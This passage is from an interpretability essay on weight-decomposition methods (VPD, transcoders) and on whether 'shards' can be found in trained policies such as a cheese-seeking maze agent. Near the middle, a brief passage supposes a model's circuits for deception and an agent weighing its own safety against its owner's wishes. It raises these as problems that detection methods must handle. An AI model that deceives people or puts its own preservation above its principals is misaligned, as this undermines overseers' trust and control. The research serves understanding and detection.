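Consider the policy in which "Anna is nearby" and "Ben is nearby" can each activate "visit". Let $a$ and $b$ be the directions for the two friends, at right angles, and $w$ the direction for visiting. The connections are $wa^\top$ and $wb^\top$, and their sum is

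$$
wa^\top + wb^\top = w(a+b)^\top,
$$

which also has rank one. An analyst can therefore treat the connections as two subcomponents or as one. Suppose that in a batch of inputs Anna is nearby on 50 and Ben on another 50. One subcomponent is needed 100 times, or two are needed 50 times each. The total importance is 100 either way, so the penalty on importance doesn't favour either division.

VPD breaks the tie with a frequency penalty. A subcomponent that the model needs $n$ times in a batch gets a penalty of $n\log_2(1+n)$. The penalty is about 666 for one subcomponent needed 100 times, but about 567 in total for two needed 50 times each. The loss is therefore lower with separate parts for Anna and Ben.

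The friends may sometimes turn up together. Suppose Anna is nearby on 54 inputs and Ben on 54, including 8 when both are there. Two parts now have a total importance of 108, against 100 for one part, so the two penalties pull in opposite directions. If $\beta$ is the weight of the frequency penalty relative to the importance penalty, the combined cost of a subcomponent is

$$
n + \beta\, n\log_2(1+n).
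$$

At $\beta = 0.5$, the value that Bushnaq and colleagues used, one part scores 433 and two score 420, where lower is better. At $\beta = 0.1$, one part scores 167 and two score 170. An analyst using $\beta = 0.5$ would therefore report two mechanisms, while an analyst using $\beta = 0.1$ would report one, for the same policy and the same inputs. The result also depends on the batch size. If the batch were 100 times as large, with everything else in proportion, one part would have the lower score even at $\beta = 0.5$, unless the analyst adjusted the other penalty to compensate.

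Bushnaq and colleagues added the penalty because, in practice, some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activations pointed along the direction they read or against it. They also offer a theoretical reason for the logarithm. Rounding the numbers in a subcomponent adds a small error each time the model uses it, so a frequently used subcomponent must be specified more precisely, and the number of extra bits it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of uses.

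That argument assumes that an error of a given size does equal damage in every subcomponent. They say they chose the form of the penalty largely by trial and error and are not confident it is the best one. They advise other researchers that setting the penalty too low tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each mixing several jobs. So how fine the decomposition is depends partly on a number that the analyst picks.

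### The parts in use

Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 38,912 subcomponents and counted one as alive if its average importance was above one in a million. Nearly three quarters did not meet that threshold.

| Layer | Allowed | Alive | Average active per token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
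| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

On average, the model uses about 2% of the live subcomponents on each token. This is evidence that the model isn't one tangled circuit, in which most subcomponents would be active on nearly every token.

In the second layer, two subcomponents that together make the model attend to recent tokens are active on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. They act through several attention heads at once, so a circuit search that treated each head as a unit would split this mechanism. Other subcomponents in the same layer are more selective, such as one for forms of "to be" and one for conjunctions like "and" and "but".

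The live subcomponents don't add up to the model's weights, so they can be complete only as an account of what the model does. For example, one 768-by-768 matrix in the second layer has only 15 live subcomponents. Unless that matrix has a rank of 15 or less, the rest of its weights lie in the remainder and in subcomponents that VPD almost never counts as needed.

### How much of the behaviour they explain

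Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the model predicts text with parts of it switched off. A lower loss means better prediction. The last column gives the share of its original training compute that the model had used when it reached the same loss.

| What stays on | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---:|---:|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
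| Needed subcomponents, with the others shrunk at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only the needed subcomponents, the model typically gives the correct next token about four fifths of the probability it did before. It then performs no better than the original model did after 12% of its training, so the subcomponents identified as needed leave out at least some of what the model learned in the other 88%.

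The results against the adversary are worse. The next table shows how far the model's predictions moved from the original's, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, as the adversary took more steps to find a damaging combination. A divergence of zero means the predictions are identical.

| Adversary's steps | Divergence |
|---:|---:|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

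Setting every weight matrix to zero gives about 67, so a long search can find a combination of parts whose removal does most of the damage of deleting the model, even though VPD counts all of those parts as unneeded. The decomposition therefore doesn't meet the requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination, and it comes close only when the search for a bad combination is short. This weakens the argument that VPD can't split mechanisms too finely, which depends on that requirement being met.

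Bushnaq and colleagues expect better adversaries to produce more robust decompositions. They don't aim for complete robustness, because of the noise from superposition, and they say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much is enough. They suggest asking which combinations of subcomponents an analyst might realistically want to remove, and on which inputs. That is reasonable for editing a model, but it would make the subcomponents themselves depend somewhat on the analyst's plans. A stricter adversary makes VPD count more subcomponents as needed, and training shapes the subcomponents around what VPD counts as needed.

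### More room, the same number of parts

To test for splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict a feedforward block's output from its input instead of rebuilding one list of activations. A per-layer transcoder replaces a single block. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and can write to several later ones.

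When they enlarged the transcoders from about 4,000 latents to about 32,000, the number of live latents grew almost in proportion. They then ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of available subcomponents, a range of about 19,000 to 156,000. The number alive stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 each time, and sparsity and reconstruction stayed about the same. They report the same pattern in every other model they have decomposed with VPD or SPD.

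Unlike with sparse autoencoders, the number of subcomponents levels off. The analyst still sets a limit on it, but above a certain point the limit stops affecting the count. The experiment varied only this limit, though. Changing the frequency penalty would presumably change the count too, given the advice that a low penalty produces fewer subcomponents.

The figure of 6,500 to 7,000 doesn't match the 9,972 in the earlier table, even though the run with the original allowance is the main decomposition. The table counts a subcomponent as alive if its average importance is above one in a million, while the comparison counts it if it activates at least once in a million tokens. This difference can't explain the gap by itself. Importance never exceeds 1, so any subcomponent that meets the table's definition must also meet the comparison's, and the comparison should give the larger count. The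 comparison may have covered fewer matrices, since transcoders replace only feedforward blocks, or required a higher importance before it counted a subcomponent as active. Bushnaq and colleagues don't reconcile the two numbers, so the number of mechanisms in this model is unclear, though the flat trend doesn't depend on which is right.

They also checked directly whether parts in a small decomposition had split in a larger one. They compared the directions in which parts write their output and counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of latents had more than one match in the larger one. Only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest.

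The contrast is partly misleading, because a subcomponent can lack a second match either because it stayed whole or because it has no match at all, and the VPD runs generally had low similarity to one another. The test shows that VPD's subcomponents seldom split the way transcoder latents do, but not that the same subcomponents recur from one run to the next.

In a toy network, SPD split the output matrix into about one subcomponent per function when the penalty on importance was too high. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced this to a mathematical bug that allowed importances to fall below zero, and fixing it removes most of the splitting.

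### The same number, different parts

Two decompositions can have the same number of parts even when the parts are very different. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix always splits into two perpendicular rank-one pieces, but the pair aligned with the axes has little in common with the pair rotated by 45 degrees.

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition of the language model with five random seeds. They matched each subcomponent in one run to the most similar subcomponent in another, then averaged the similarities of these pairs. Each subcomponent reads along one direction and writes along another, so they compared the two directions both separately and together.

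| What they compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---:|
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents before training | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.35 |
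| Per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained in the usual way | 0.61 |

The third figure is much lower than the first two because the similarity of two whole subcomponents is the similarity of their read directions multiplied by that of their write directions. That figure is far above chance but low for a method that is supposed to find a model's mechanisms. The comparison is also lenient, because several subcomponents in one run can share the same best match in the other.

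An average similarity of 0.28 could arise in two ways. About 27% of subcomponents might recur exactly while the rest match no better than chance, which would mean there is a reproducible core. Or every subcomponent might loosely resemble one in the other run, with no exact copies. Telling these apart requires looking at the full spread of similarities.

Part of the disagreement could be harmless, if runs only differ in how they divide parts that the model always uses together, as in the output matrices of the toy networks. If this were the main cause, grouping subcomponents that are active together should restore agreement, but it raised the average only from 0.28 to 0.32. This test is weak because the grouping method was not carefully tuned.

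The training objective seems to affect consistency more than whether a method decomposes weights or activations. Transcoders usually learn to reproduce each block's output, including variation that has no effect on the model's predictions. VPD has to reproduce only the final predictions, and transcoders trained that way are no more consistent than VPD. Training on final predictions presumably allows more solutions because there are fewer numbers to match.

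More agreement doesn't mean a better account of the model, though. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feedforward blocks with transcoders trained on the final output. These raised the model's loss by as little as 0.18 when each received the original model's activations, as in training. When each received activations containing the earlier transcoders' errors, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. The transcoders had learned to produce the right output under particular conditions without copying what the blocks do. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under both conditions, so it was less accurate than the best transcoders in the first condition, but its parts behaved more like pieces of the original model.

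Early in their paper, Bushnaq and colleagues write that components with all the desired properties would be strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms, if such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. In an appendix on the seeds, they are less sure there is one correct set. Networks may be easy to train because so many different weight settings work well. They think there could likewise be "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all faithful to the same network.

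That would explain the results, but so would imperfect training, as with sparse autoencoders. The adversary can still find damaging combinations in the main decomposition, so its parts do not yet meet the method's own standard. It would be useful to test whether decompositions that withstand longer searches by the adversary are also more alike.

### One part for German

A part can be useful even if it isn't unique. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a follow-up from Goodfire, uses the same decomposition to remove the model's ability to predict German. It first describes adjusting the strength of 16 subcomponents that seemed relevant, but this also damaged the model's ability to predict French, Spanish and Italian. Most of the 16 turned out to have labels about foreign languages in general.

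Only one subcomponent had a label that mentioned German and nothing else. Training the strength of that subcomponent on about four German tokens reversed its sign and reduced German prediction to chance. A standard fine-tuning method needed 32 tokens to do this with similarly little damage to English. French and Spanish were almost unaffected.

However, the model got worse at Italian, and a closer look at the texts that activated the subcomponent suggested that it was not purely German. The experiment is good evidence that the subcomponent does something specific, but weaker evidence that German is a natural unit in the model, since the subcomponent closest to it also affected Italian. The experiment used only one decomposition, so it doesn't show whether another seed would produce a subcomponent for German, one for both German and Italian, or neither.

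### Grouping subcomponents

A subcomponent belongs to one weight matrix, but a mechanism may span several. VPD therefore needs a second step that groups subcomponents into components. Bushnaq and colleagues use the same description-length formula as APD, in which $\alpha$ is the length added by each rank-one piece inside an active component.

The procedure starts with each subcomponent in its own group. At each step it merges two groups, usually a pair whose merger gives one of the shortest descriptions. The choice is partly random so that an early mistake doesn't determine the final grouping. The procedure continues until one group is left, then goes back to the point where merging stopped shortening the description.

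The analyst still chooses $\alpha$. With 9,972 groups and an $\alpha$ of 1, the method merges two subcomponents that the model uses equally often if each is active in more than about 13% of the other's uses. With an $\alpha$ of 10, the threshold is about 60%. Bushnaq and colleagues did not search carefully for a good value, and they rarely used the grouping because single subcomponents were usually interpretable already. This was reasonable for their purposes, but it means they haven't proposed a firm list of the model's full mechanisms.

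The order of the steps also affects the result. Suppose two subcomponents cancel each other out on some input, like the weights of 5 and −5 in the earlier example. VPD has to count both as needed, because the adversary can shrink one without the other. If they had formed one component from the start, the adversary could only have shrunk them together, and VPD could have counted the component as unneeded. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much this matters in practice, and suggest that a future method could group subcomponents during training.

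The method may also split up mechanisms that work across positions in a text, because it groups subcomponents based only on which ones are active on the same token. To copy a word, for example, a language model uses some parts at the current position and others at the word's earlier occurrence. These parts might never be active on the same token, so the method could put them in separate groups even though they belong to one copying mechanism.

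Much of the evidence about VPD comes from the people who developed it. Mayner tested the grouping step in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, a write-up on Goodfire's site that has not been peer reviewed. Mayner took 20 decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms and grouped their subcomponents in ten ways. Grouping by how strongly the subcomponents' importances rise and fall together recovered the mechanisms almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

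Mayner gave the method the correct number of mechanisms, so the score applies only when the analyst already knows that number. The score also depended on the importance threshold above which a subcomponent counted as active. It was 0.98 with a threshold of 0.1, but 0.76 with VPD's default of 0.01. On another 27 decompositions with known groups built in, grouping subcomponents by shared activity did no better than chance.

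No correct number of groups was available for the language model, so Mayner compared 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 groups by how well they compressed the model without harming its predictions. The score was best at 1,024 and worse with fewer or more groups, whereas the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders kept falling as dictionaries grew. That makes 1,024 a better-supported choice than most, but it is the best of four numbers for one purpose, and a different score could favour another.

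### Which description should be shortest

Sparse autoencoders look for short descriptions of a network's activations, while VPD looks for short descriptions of the weights the network uses on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they ultimately want a short description of the computation itself, including its nonlinear steps, rather than either of these.

Two subcomponents can receive the same penalties in VPD even if one takes much more explanation. Suppose two rank-one subcomponents feed the same layer of neurons, but one writes to a single neuron and the other writes a little to all 3,072. If both are needed equally often, VPD penalizes them equally. But explaining the second requires describing what thousands of nonlinear neurons do with its output, rather than just one. A penalty that accounted for this difference might lead to a different decomposition of the same weights.

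Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. Instead, they limit its rank and penalise how often it is active, and they have no reason to think that these are the best substitutes. This matters more for uniqueness than the variation between seeds does. Better training might make every run produce the same parts, but those parts would still be the simplest only by the measure the analyst chose.

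They also propose making the level of detail adjustable. VPD now mostly classifies a subcomponent as either needed or not, but a future version could rank subcomponents by how much accuracy the description would lose without them. An analyst could then get either a short, rough account of what the model did on an input or a long, precise one from the same decomposition. This would remove one arbitrary choice, the cut-off for counting a subcomponent as needed. It wouldn't move the boundaries between subcomponents, so the connections from Anna and Ben to "visit" would still form one part or two, depending on the frequency penalty.

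A reader of the forum post announcing VPD raised a different worry. Because the method looks for parts that matter on only a few tokens, it might miss the circuits most worth finding, such as those behind a model's attempts to deceive, which might be active on a large share of tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues replied that VPD can find parts that are active on many tokens, as it did with attention to recent tokens, but that it would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer that were all active on every token. In principle, it should be able to separate circuits active on only some of the data, unless they are always active at the same times.

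This is because VPD distinguishes mechanisms by which inputs they are needed on. If an agent weighs its own safety and its owner's wishes in every decision, an analyst can't tell from the importances whether it uses one mechanism or two.

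## From mechanisms to shards in a trained policy

An analyst with a complete list of an agent's mechanisms would still have to work out which of them are shards. A shard has to influence the agent's decisions, be active only in some contexts, and come from similar reinforcement events. With the trained network, the analyst can test whether a mechanism influences decisions by ablating it, and can find the contexts in which it is active by running the network on many inputs. The reinforcement events are harder to recover because the weights contain no record of them.

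Training turns the starting weights $\theta_0$ into the final ones by adding a long series of updates:

$$
\theta_T = \theta_0 + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_T.
$$

Methods like SPD and VPD decompose $\theta_T$, but different terms can add up to the same $\theta_T$. Two agents could reach identical weights through different rewards. They would have the same mechanisms, active in the same contexts, but under the definition, those mechanisms could form different shards in each agent.

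### An agent that looks for cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looked for something close to shards in a real agent. Alex Turner, who co-wrote the essay that introduced shards, supervised the work. The agent is a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters, which Langosco and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning. Its input is an image of a maze, and at each step it moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. During training it received a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the top-right corner instead.

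To find out what determines whether the agent goes for the cheese or the corner, Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the two separate at a deciding square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A regression was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the deciding square to the cheese in steps, and from the deciding square to the cheese in a straight line. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was larger.

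If the agent were only trying to reach the cheese quickly, its behavior would depend on the number of steps and not on the straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues therefore suggest that seeing the cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it, much as shard theory would predict. The evidence is fairly thin. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the regression's accuracy only to 81.7%. They also ran the regression on 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, using about 550 mazes for each. More steps to the cheese made the agent less likely to pursue it in all 13 networks. A longer straight-line distance had the same effect in nine, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

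The agent seems to have a cheese-shard and a corner-shard, but the definition is hard to apply strictly here. Every reward in training came from reaching cheese, and the cheese was always near the corner, so the same events strengthened both tendencies. They are two shards if we group them by context, but arguably one if we group them by history. We could separate them by treating single moves as the events, since the agent may have learned to head for the corner from early moves across the maze and to approach the cheese from the last few moves. That seems reasonable, but the definition doesn't require it.

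### Eleven channels

Mini and colleagues then chose a layer about halfway through the network. Its activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly corresponds to positions in the maze. They went through the channels by eye and found 11 in which the high values appeared where the cheese was.

To test these 11, they replaced the channels' activations with ones from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the deciding square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. If the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%. They also measured the average change in the probabilities of the agent's moves, this time across every free square in 30 mazes, and repeated the measurement with 11 random channels from the rest:

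| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---:|---:|
| The 11 chosen channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The chosen channels, unlike the random ones, respond to the position of the cheese. But about 70% of their effect remains when the cheese stays where it was, so they must carry other information too. Mini and colleagues admit that the effect is weaker than they would expect if the channels only tracked cheese, and that they may have picked channels that happen to have large effects.

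Editing these channels can also redirect the agent. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to a large positive value often made the agent go to the corresponding part of the maze. To compare interventions, Mini and colleagues took the shortest path to a target square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along it. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, this mean averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the target worked better than either, which suggests that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they didn't find.

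Mini and colleagues also intervened on the whole layer. They subtracted its activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese, and called the result the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector while the agent ran made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They made a similar vector for the top-right corner. Adding that one drew the agent towards the corner, while subtracting it had no effect. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects.

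This is good evidence that the network handles the cheese and the corner at least partly separately, but much weaker evidence about where a cheese-shard begins and ends. The study has a list of 11 channels, a shorter list of seven that the researchers call "effective", and a single channel that accounts for most of the effect by itself, and the true mechanism is larger than any of these. The channels may also be part of the agent's perception rather than its motivation. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, as we would expect if the vector carried the cheese's location and some later part of the network turned that location into a preference. The analyst has to choose whether the shard includes the part that detects the cheese, the part that forms the preference, or both.

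### Four mechanisms and two ways to group them

Context and history can conflict even when we know every mechanism. In an invented example, every maze starts at a junction and ends in a large room. A yellow corridor leads to the side of the room with cheese, a blue corridor to the side with water, and the agent gets the same reward for reaching either target. The policy has four mechanisms. "Yellow" and "blue" are both active at the junction, and each pushes the agent into its own corridor. "Cheese" and "water" are both active in the room, where the agent can see both targets, and each pushes it towards its own. Because each corridor ends beside its own target, the agent nearly always takes the yellow corridor and then goes to the cheese, or takes the blue corridor and then goes to the water.

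In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a reward changes each mechanism's strength $s$ in proportion to its effect on the log-probability of the chosen move. If the agent takes the yellow corridor with probability $p$, where $p$ comes from a softmax over the two strengths, then

$$
\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial s_{\text{yellow}}} = 1-p, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial s_{\text{blue}}} = -(1-p).
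$$

A reward for taking yellow therefore strengthens "yellow" and weakens "blue". If both choices in the maze are even and the reward and learning rate are 1, the changes are:

| Mechanism | Active at | After yellow, then cheese | After blue, then water |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Yellow | Junction | +½ | −½ |
| Blue | Junction | −½ | +½ |
| Cheese | Room | +½ | −½ |
| Water | Room | −½ | +½ |

If we group the mechanisms by when they are active, we get a junction-shard (yellow and blue) and a room-shard (cheese and water). If we group them by which rewards strengthened them, we get a cheese-shard (yellow and cheese) and a water-shard (blue and water). Each shard in one grouping shares one mechanism with each shard in the other.

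Only the grouping by history looks like a list of things the agent values. VPD's grouping step uses activity alone, so it would favour the other grouping. This problem could be common, because two shards can compete over a decision only if both are active when the agent makes it. Grouping by activity will therefore tend to merge competing shards, whose conflicts the theory is supposed to explain.

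### A dictionary of updates

To group by history, an analyst needs data from training. In a short LessWrong post, *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*, Jacob Drori (2025) proposed a way to use it. He takes "contextually activated computations" to be directions in a network's weight space, the kind that APD, SPD and L3D look for. He replaces "reinforcement events" with reinforcement learning's weight updates, and counts two updates as similar if they fall in the same cluster. Because one update might belong to several clusters, he suggests training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the updates and treating the updates that activate each latent as a cluster. A shard is then one of the SAE's decoder vectors.

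Drori calls these definitions somewhat arbitrary and chose them because they are quick to implement. That is an advantage over the original definition, which can't be run. They also extend the reasoning behind parameter decomposition from the weights to the updates that produced them.

The number of shards depends on the choice of dictionary, though. In the invented example, the two columns of changes are exact opposites. An ordinary SAE can't use negative strengths, so it needs two latents, and each decoder vector involves all four mechanisms. An SAE that allows negative strengths, like the one Nelson and colleagues built, needs only one latent. By Drori's definition, the agent therefore has two shards under the first SAE and one under the second.

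The number of latents is also a setting. If a larger dictionary had one latent for reaching the cheese from the left and another for reaching it from below, both would be shards by definition, so feature splitting would become the splitting of values. A new random seed could change the list too, as it does for SAEs trained on activations. (The seed of the reinforcement learning is a different matter, because it produces a different agent, which may really have different shards.)

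Replacing events with updates can also lose information, because reinforcement learning usually averages over many episodes before it changes the weights. If one update averaged a yellow-and-cheese episode with a blue-and-water episode, the changes in the table would cancel, and the update would show no trace of either episode. Using the gradient from each episode would avoid this, but there would be far more gradients to store.

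Drori lists three practical obstacles. Storing the updates takes a lot of memory, the SAE would be enormous, and it may be impossible to rebuild an update from a reasonable number of latents, say 100. For the maze network, one update has 3.5 million entries, or 14 megabytes at 32 bits per entry, so 100,000 updates take 1.4 terabytes. An SAE with only 1,000 latents would have about 7 billion parameters, 2,000 times as many as the network.

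To reduce memory use, he suggests using only some of the weights, or training the SAE alongside the agent and keeping only the most recent updates. To make the SAE smaller, he points to L3D, in which Chrisman and colleagues save space by making each direction low-rank. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank one can be stored as 2,000 numbers instead of a million. L3D would need different data, however, because the gradients it normally reconstructs contain no information about reward.

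### Whether the updates are sparse

Drori is hopeful about the third obstacle, the number of latents, because of research on language models. Many people expect reinforcement learning to strengthen or weaken a few circuits that a language model already has, in which case a few latents might be enough to describe each update. He cites *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, in which Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of published models before and after this kind of training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same to within 0.00001, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts.

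The weights that changed were spread over nearly all the matrices. Training only these weights seems to be enough. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training with all the other weights frozen, the new model performed at least as well as the model from the first run, and more than 90% of the two models' weights were the same.

This finding concerns how many weights change, so it doesn't show that a few latents could rebuild an update. An update that changes 5% of the weights in an 8-billion-parameter model still changes 400 million numbers. If each update changed a different random 5%, no dictionary of a practical size could rebuild them from 100 latents. Conversely, a single latent could rebuild an update that changed every weight, if the same pattern of changes kept recurring. Mukherjee and colleagues also mostly compared models before and after the whole of training, while the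 SAE would have to rebuild single updates.

Another of their results makes the low-rank shortcut look doubtful. On average, the total change to a weight matrix had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. A hundred rank-one latents add up to a matrix of rank 100 at most, while a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can have rank 4,096. The latents might still approximate the change well if most of it lies in a few directions and the rest is noise. Rank alone can't show whether this is the case, because tiny and large directions add equally to it.

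The sparsity may also come largely from how computers store numbers. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights look unchanged after a single step of reinforcement learning, although about 99% of the gradients are not zero. Language models usually compute with BF16, a 16-bit format that can't register a change to a weight $w$ smaller than about $|w|/256$, or about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. A typical step in this kind of training is about 0.000003, so the stored value of such a weight changes only after about 26 steps in the same direction. Training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where the small steps add up and the updates are dense.

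*The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that, even by a count designed for BF16, 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Rounding could explain much of this difference too, because reinforcement learning typically uses smaller steps. Mukherjee and colleagues instead stress that during reinforcement learning the model learns from text it was already likely to write. In one of their tests, supervised fine-tuning on such text also left about 90% of weights unchanged. Neither explanation requires reinforcement learning to act on only a few circuits.

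Rounding also affects how to read the comparison of random seeds. Two runs that differed only in their seed each changed 36.7% of the weights, and 60.5% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 36.7% expected by chance. This overlap might mean that both runs strengthened the same circuits, but some of it would probably appear even if they had strengthened different ones, because both runs started from the same model and rounding is less likely to hide a change to a small weight than to a large one.

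Training a dictionary on real updates would be a more direct test, and the closest attempt so far seems to be *Gradient Atoms* (2026). It breaks down the gradients that individual documents produce during fine-tuning into sparse components, called atoms. The most coherent atoms matched recognisable types of task and could steer the model. This suggests that similar training examples push the weights in shared directions. However, the gradients came from fine-tuning on documents, not from rewards. Scaling the dictionary to 1,000 or more atoms is also still only planned, so it is unclear whether the atoms would split as latents do.

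### Giving each mechanism a history

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest working in the other direction, first decomposing the trained network with VPD and then expressing each gradient from training in terms of the resulting subcomponents. This would describe each update as a list of the subcomponents it strengthened, weakened or modified, plus anything it added that they don't cover. The numbers in the table for the yellow and blue corridors are a list of this kind. Bushnaq and colleagues mention the idea as future work to help explain what each training step teaches a model, and do not connect it with shards. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to apply this idea or Drori's proposal to an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

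Subcomponents look like a better starting point for finding shards than the decoder vectors of Drori's SAE. A decoder vector describes a change that recurred during training, which needn't match any computation in the final network. A subcomponent is at least meant to be such a computation, and projecting the training gradients onto the subcomponents would show how training changed them. An analyst could then group the subcomponents that the same rewards had strengthened.

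Several choices remain. One is how to measure how much an update strengthens each subcomponent, because subcomponents needn't be at right angles and there is more than one way to do it. Suppose two subcomponents are 60 degrees apart and an update points exactly along one of them. If we measure how far the update extends in each direction, it strengthens the other subcomponent half as much. But it doesn't strengthen the other one at all if we measure by the combination of the two that rebuilds the update.

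Much of an update may also fall outside the subcomponents. The decomposed language model had 9,972 live subcomponents and about 28 million weights, so an update in a random direction would have less than 0.04% of its squared length in the space the subcomponents span. Real updates aren't random and should overlap with that space much more, but nobody has measured how much more. The problem is probably worst early in training, when the final network's mechanisms may not exist yet for an update to strengthen.

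A subcomponent's history would also depend on the decomposition that defines it. Bushnaq and colleagues' decompositions differed considerably between seeds, so each would give different subcomponents with different histories. Those histories might still fall into the same few groups. If grouping by history gave similar shards regardless of the decomposition used, that would be good evidence for shards even without a unique set of mechanisms. The test needs only one training run with saved gradients and several decompositions of the trained network.

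### The policy and the network that computes it

So far, the question has been whether one network has a unique division, but many networks can compute the same policy. Some differences between these networks are trivial. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the neuron's effect on the rest of the network.

Other differences affect the parts. Let $c$ be 1 if the cheese is to the right and 0 otherwise, let $r$ be 1 if the corner is to the right and 0 otherwise, and suppose the agent's preference for moving right is $c + r$. One network could compute this with a neuron for $c$ and a neuron for $r$. Another could use three neurons:

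$$
c + r = \text{ReLU}(c-r) + \text{ReLU}(r-c) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(c+r-1).
$$

One of these is active when only the cheese is to the right, another when only the corner is, and the third when both are. The two sides are equal for all four possible observations, so the networks have exactly the same policy. But the first network has a cheese mechanism and a corner mechanism, while the second has three mechanisms that are never active together. Removing the first network's cheese neuron makes the agent indifferent to cheese everywhere, whereas removing the second network's cheese-only neuron doesn't change the agent's preference when the corner is also to the right.

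Even a perfect method for dividing weights would therefore describe the network, not the policy. That is fine for a theory about how training shapes a network, but it means nobody could count an agent's shards from its behaviour alone. Whether a network has shards may also depend on its training history. Suppose we train a new network to imitate the maze agent's moves, without any rewards, until it behaves identically. On a strict reading, the new network has no shards, because no reinforcement event shaped it, unless the rewards that shaped the original agent count.

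### Approximate shards

A shard theorist could reply that this matters little, because the theory needs only groupings that are roughly right and make good predictions. The maze study supports this reply. Mini and colleagues could predict many of the agent's choices and redirect it with a single edit, without fully decomposing the network or defining where the cheese-seeking part ended.

The regression doesn't favour two shards over one. It reduced the prediction error from 28.6% to 17.6% using only distances in the maze, and an agent with a single preference that weighed the cheese and the corner by distance could make the same choices. The interventions are better evidence for the theory, since the researchers could weaken the pull of the cheese and strengthen the pull of the corner separately.

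How precise the groupings need to be depends on how shards combine. Suppose two mechanisms push the agent towards the cheese with strengths 3 and 2, and one pushes it towards the corner with strength 4. If the strengths add up, the cheese wins by 5 to 4 whether we call the first two mechanisms one shard or two. If each shard instead had one vote, the cheese would win two to one when we count the mechanisms separately, but tie with the corner when we merge them. The reply therefore works well if influences add up, but badly if shards negotiate as players. The maze agent fits neither theory neatly. The effects of the two vectors combined, as they would under addition, but under simple addition the cheese vector should also have had an effect when the researchers added it.

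An approximate grouping can still be wrong, and further training is one way to test it. In the invented example, suppose the agent now starts every episode in the room and earns a reward only for the cheese. If "yellow" and "cheese" form one shard in any useful sense, the agent should later be more likely to take the yellow corridor, even though the new training never rewarded that choice. If its choice at the junction stays the same, the two mechanisms no longer work as a unit despite their shared history, and treating them as one shard would predict the agent's behaviour less well than treating them separately.
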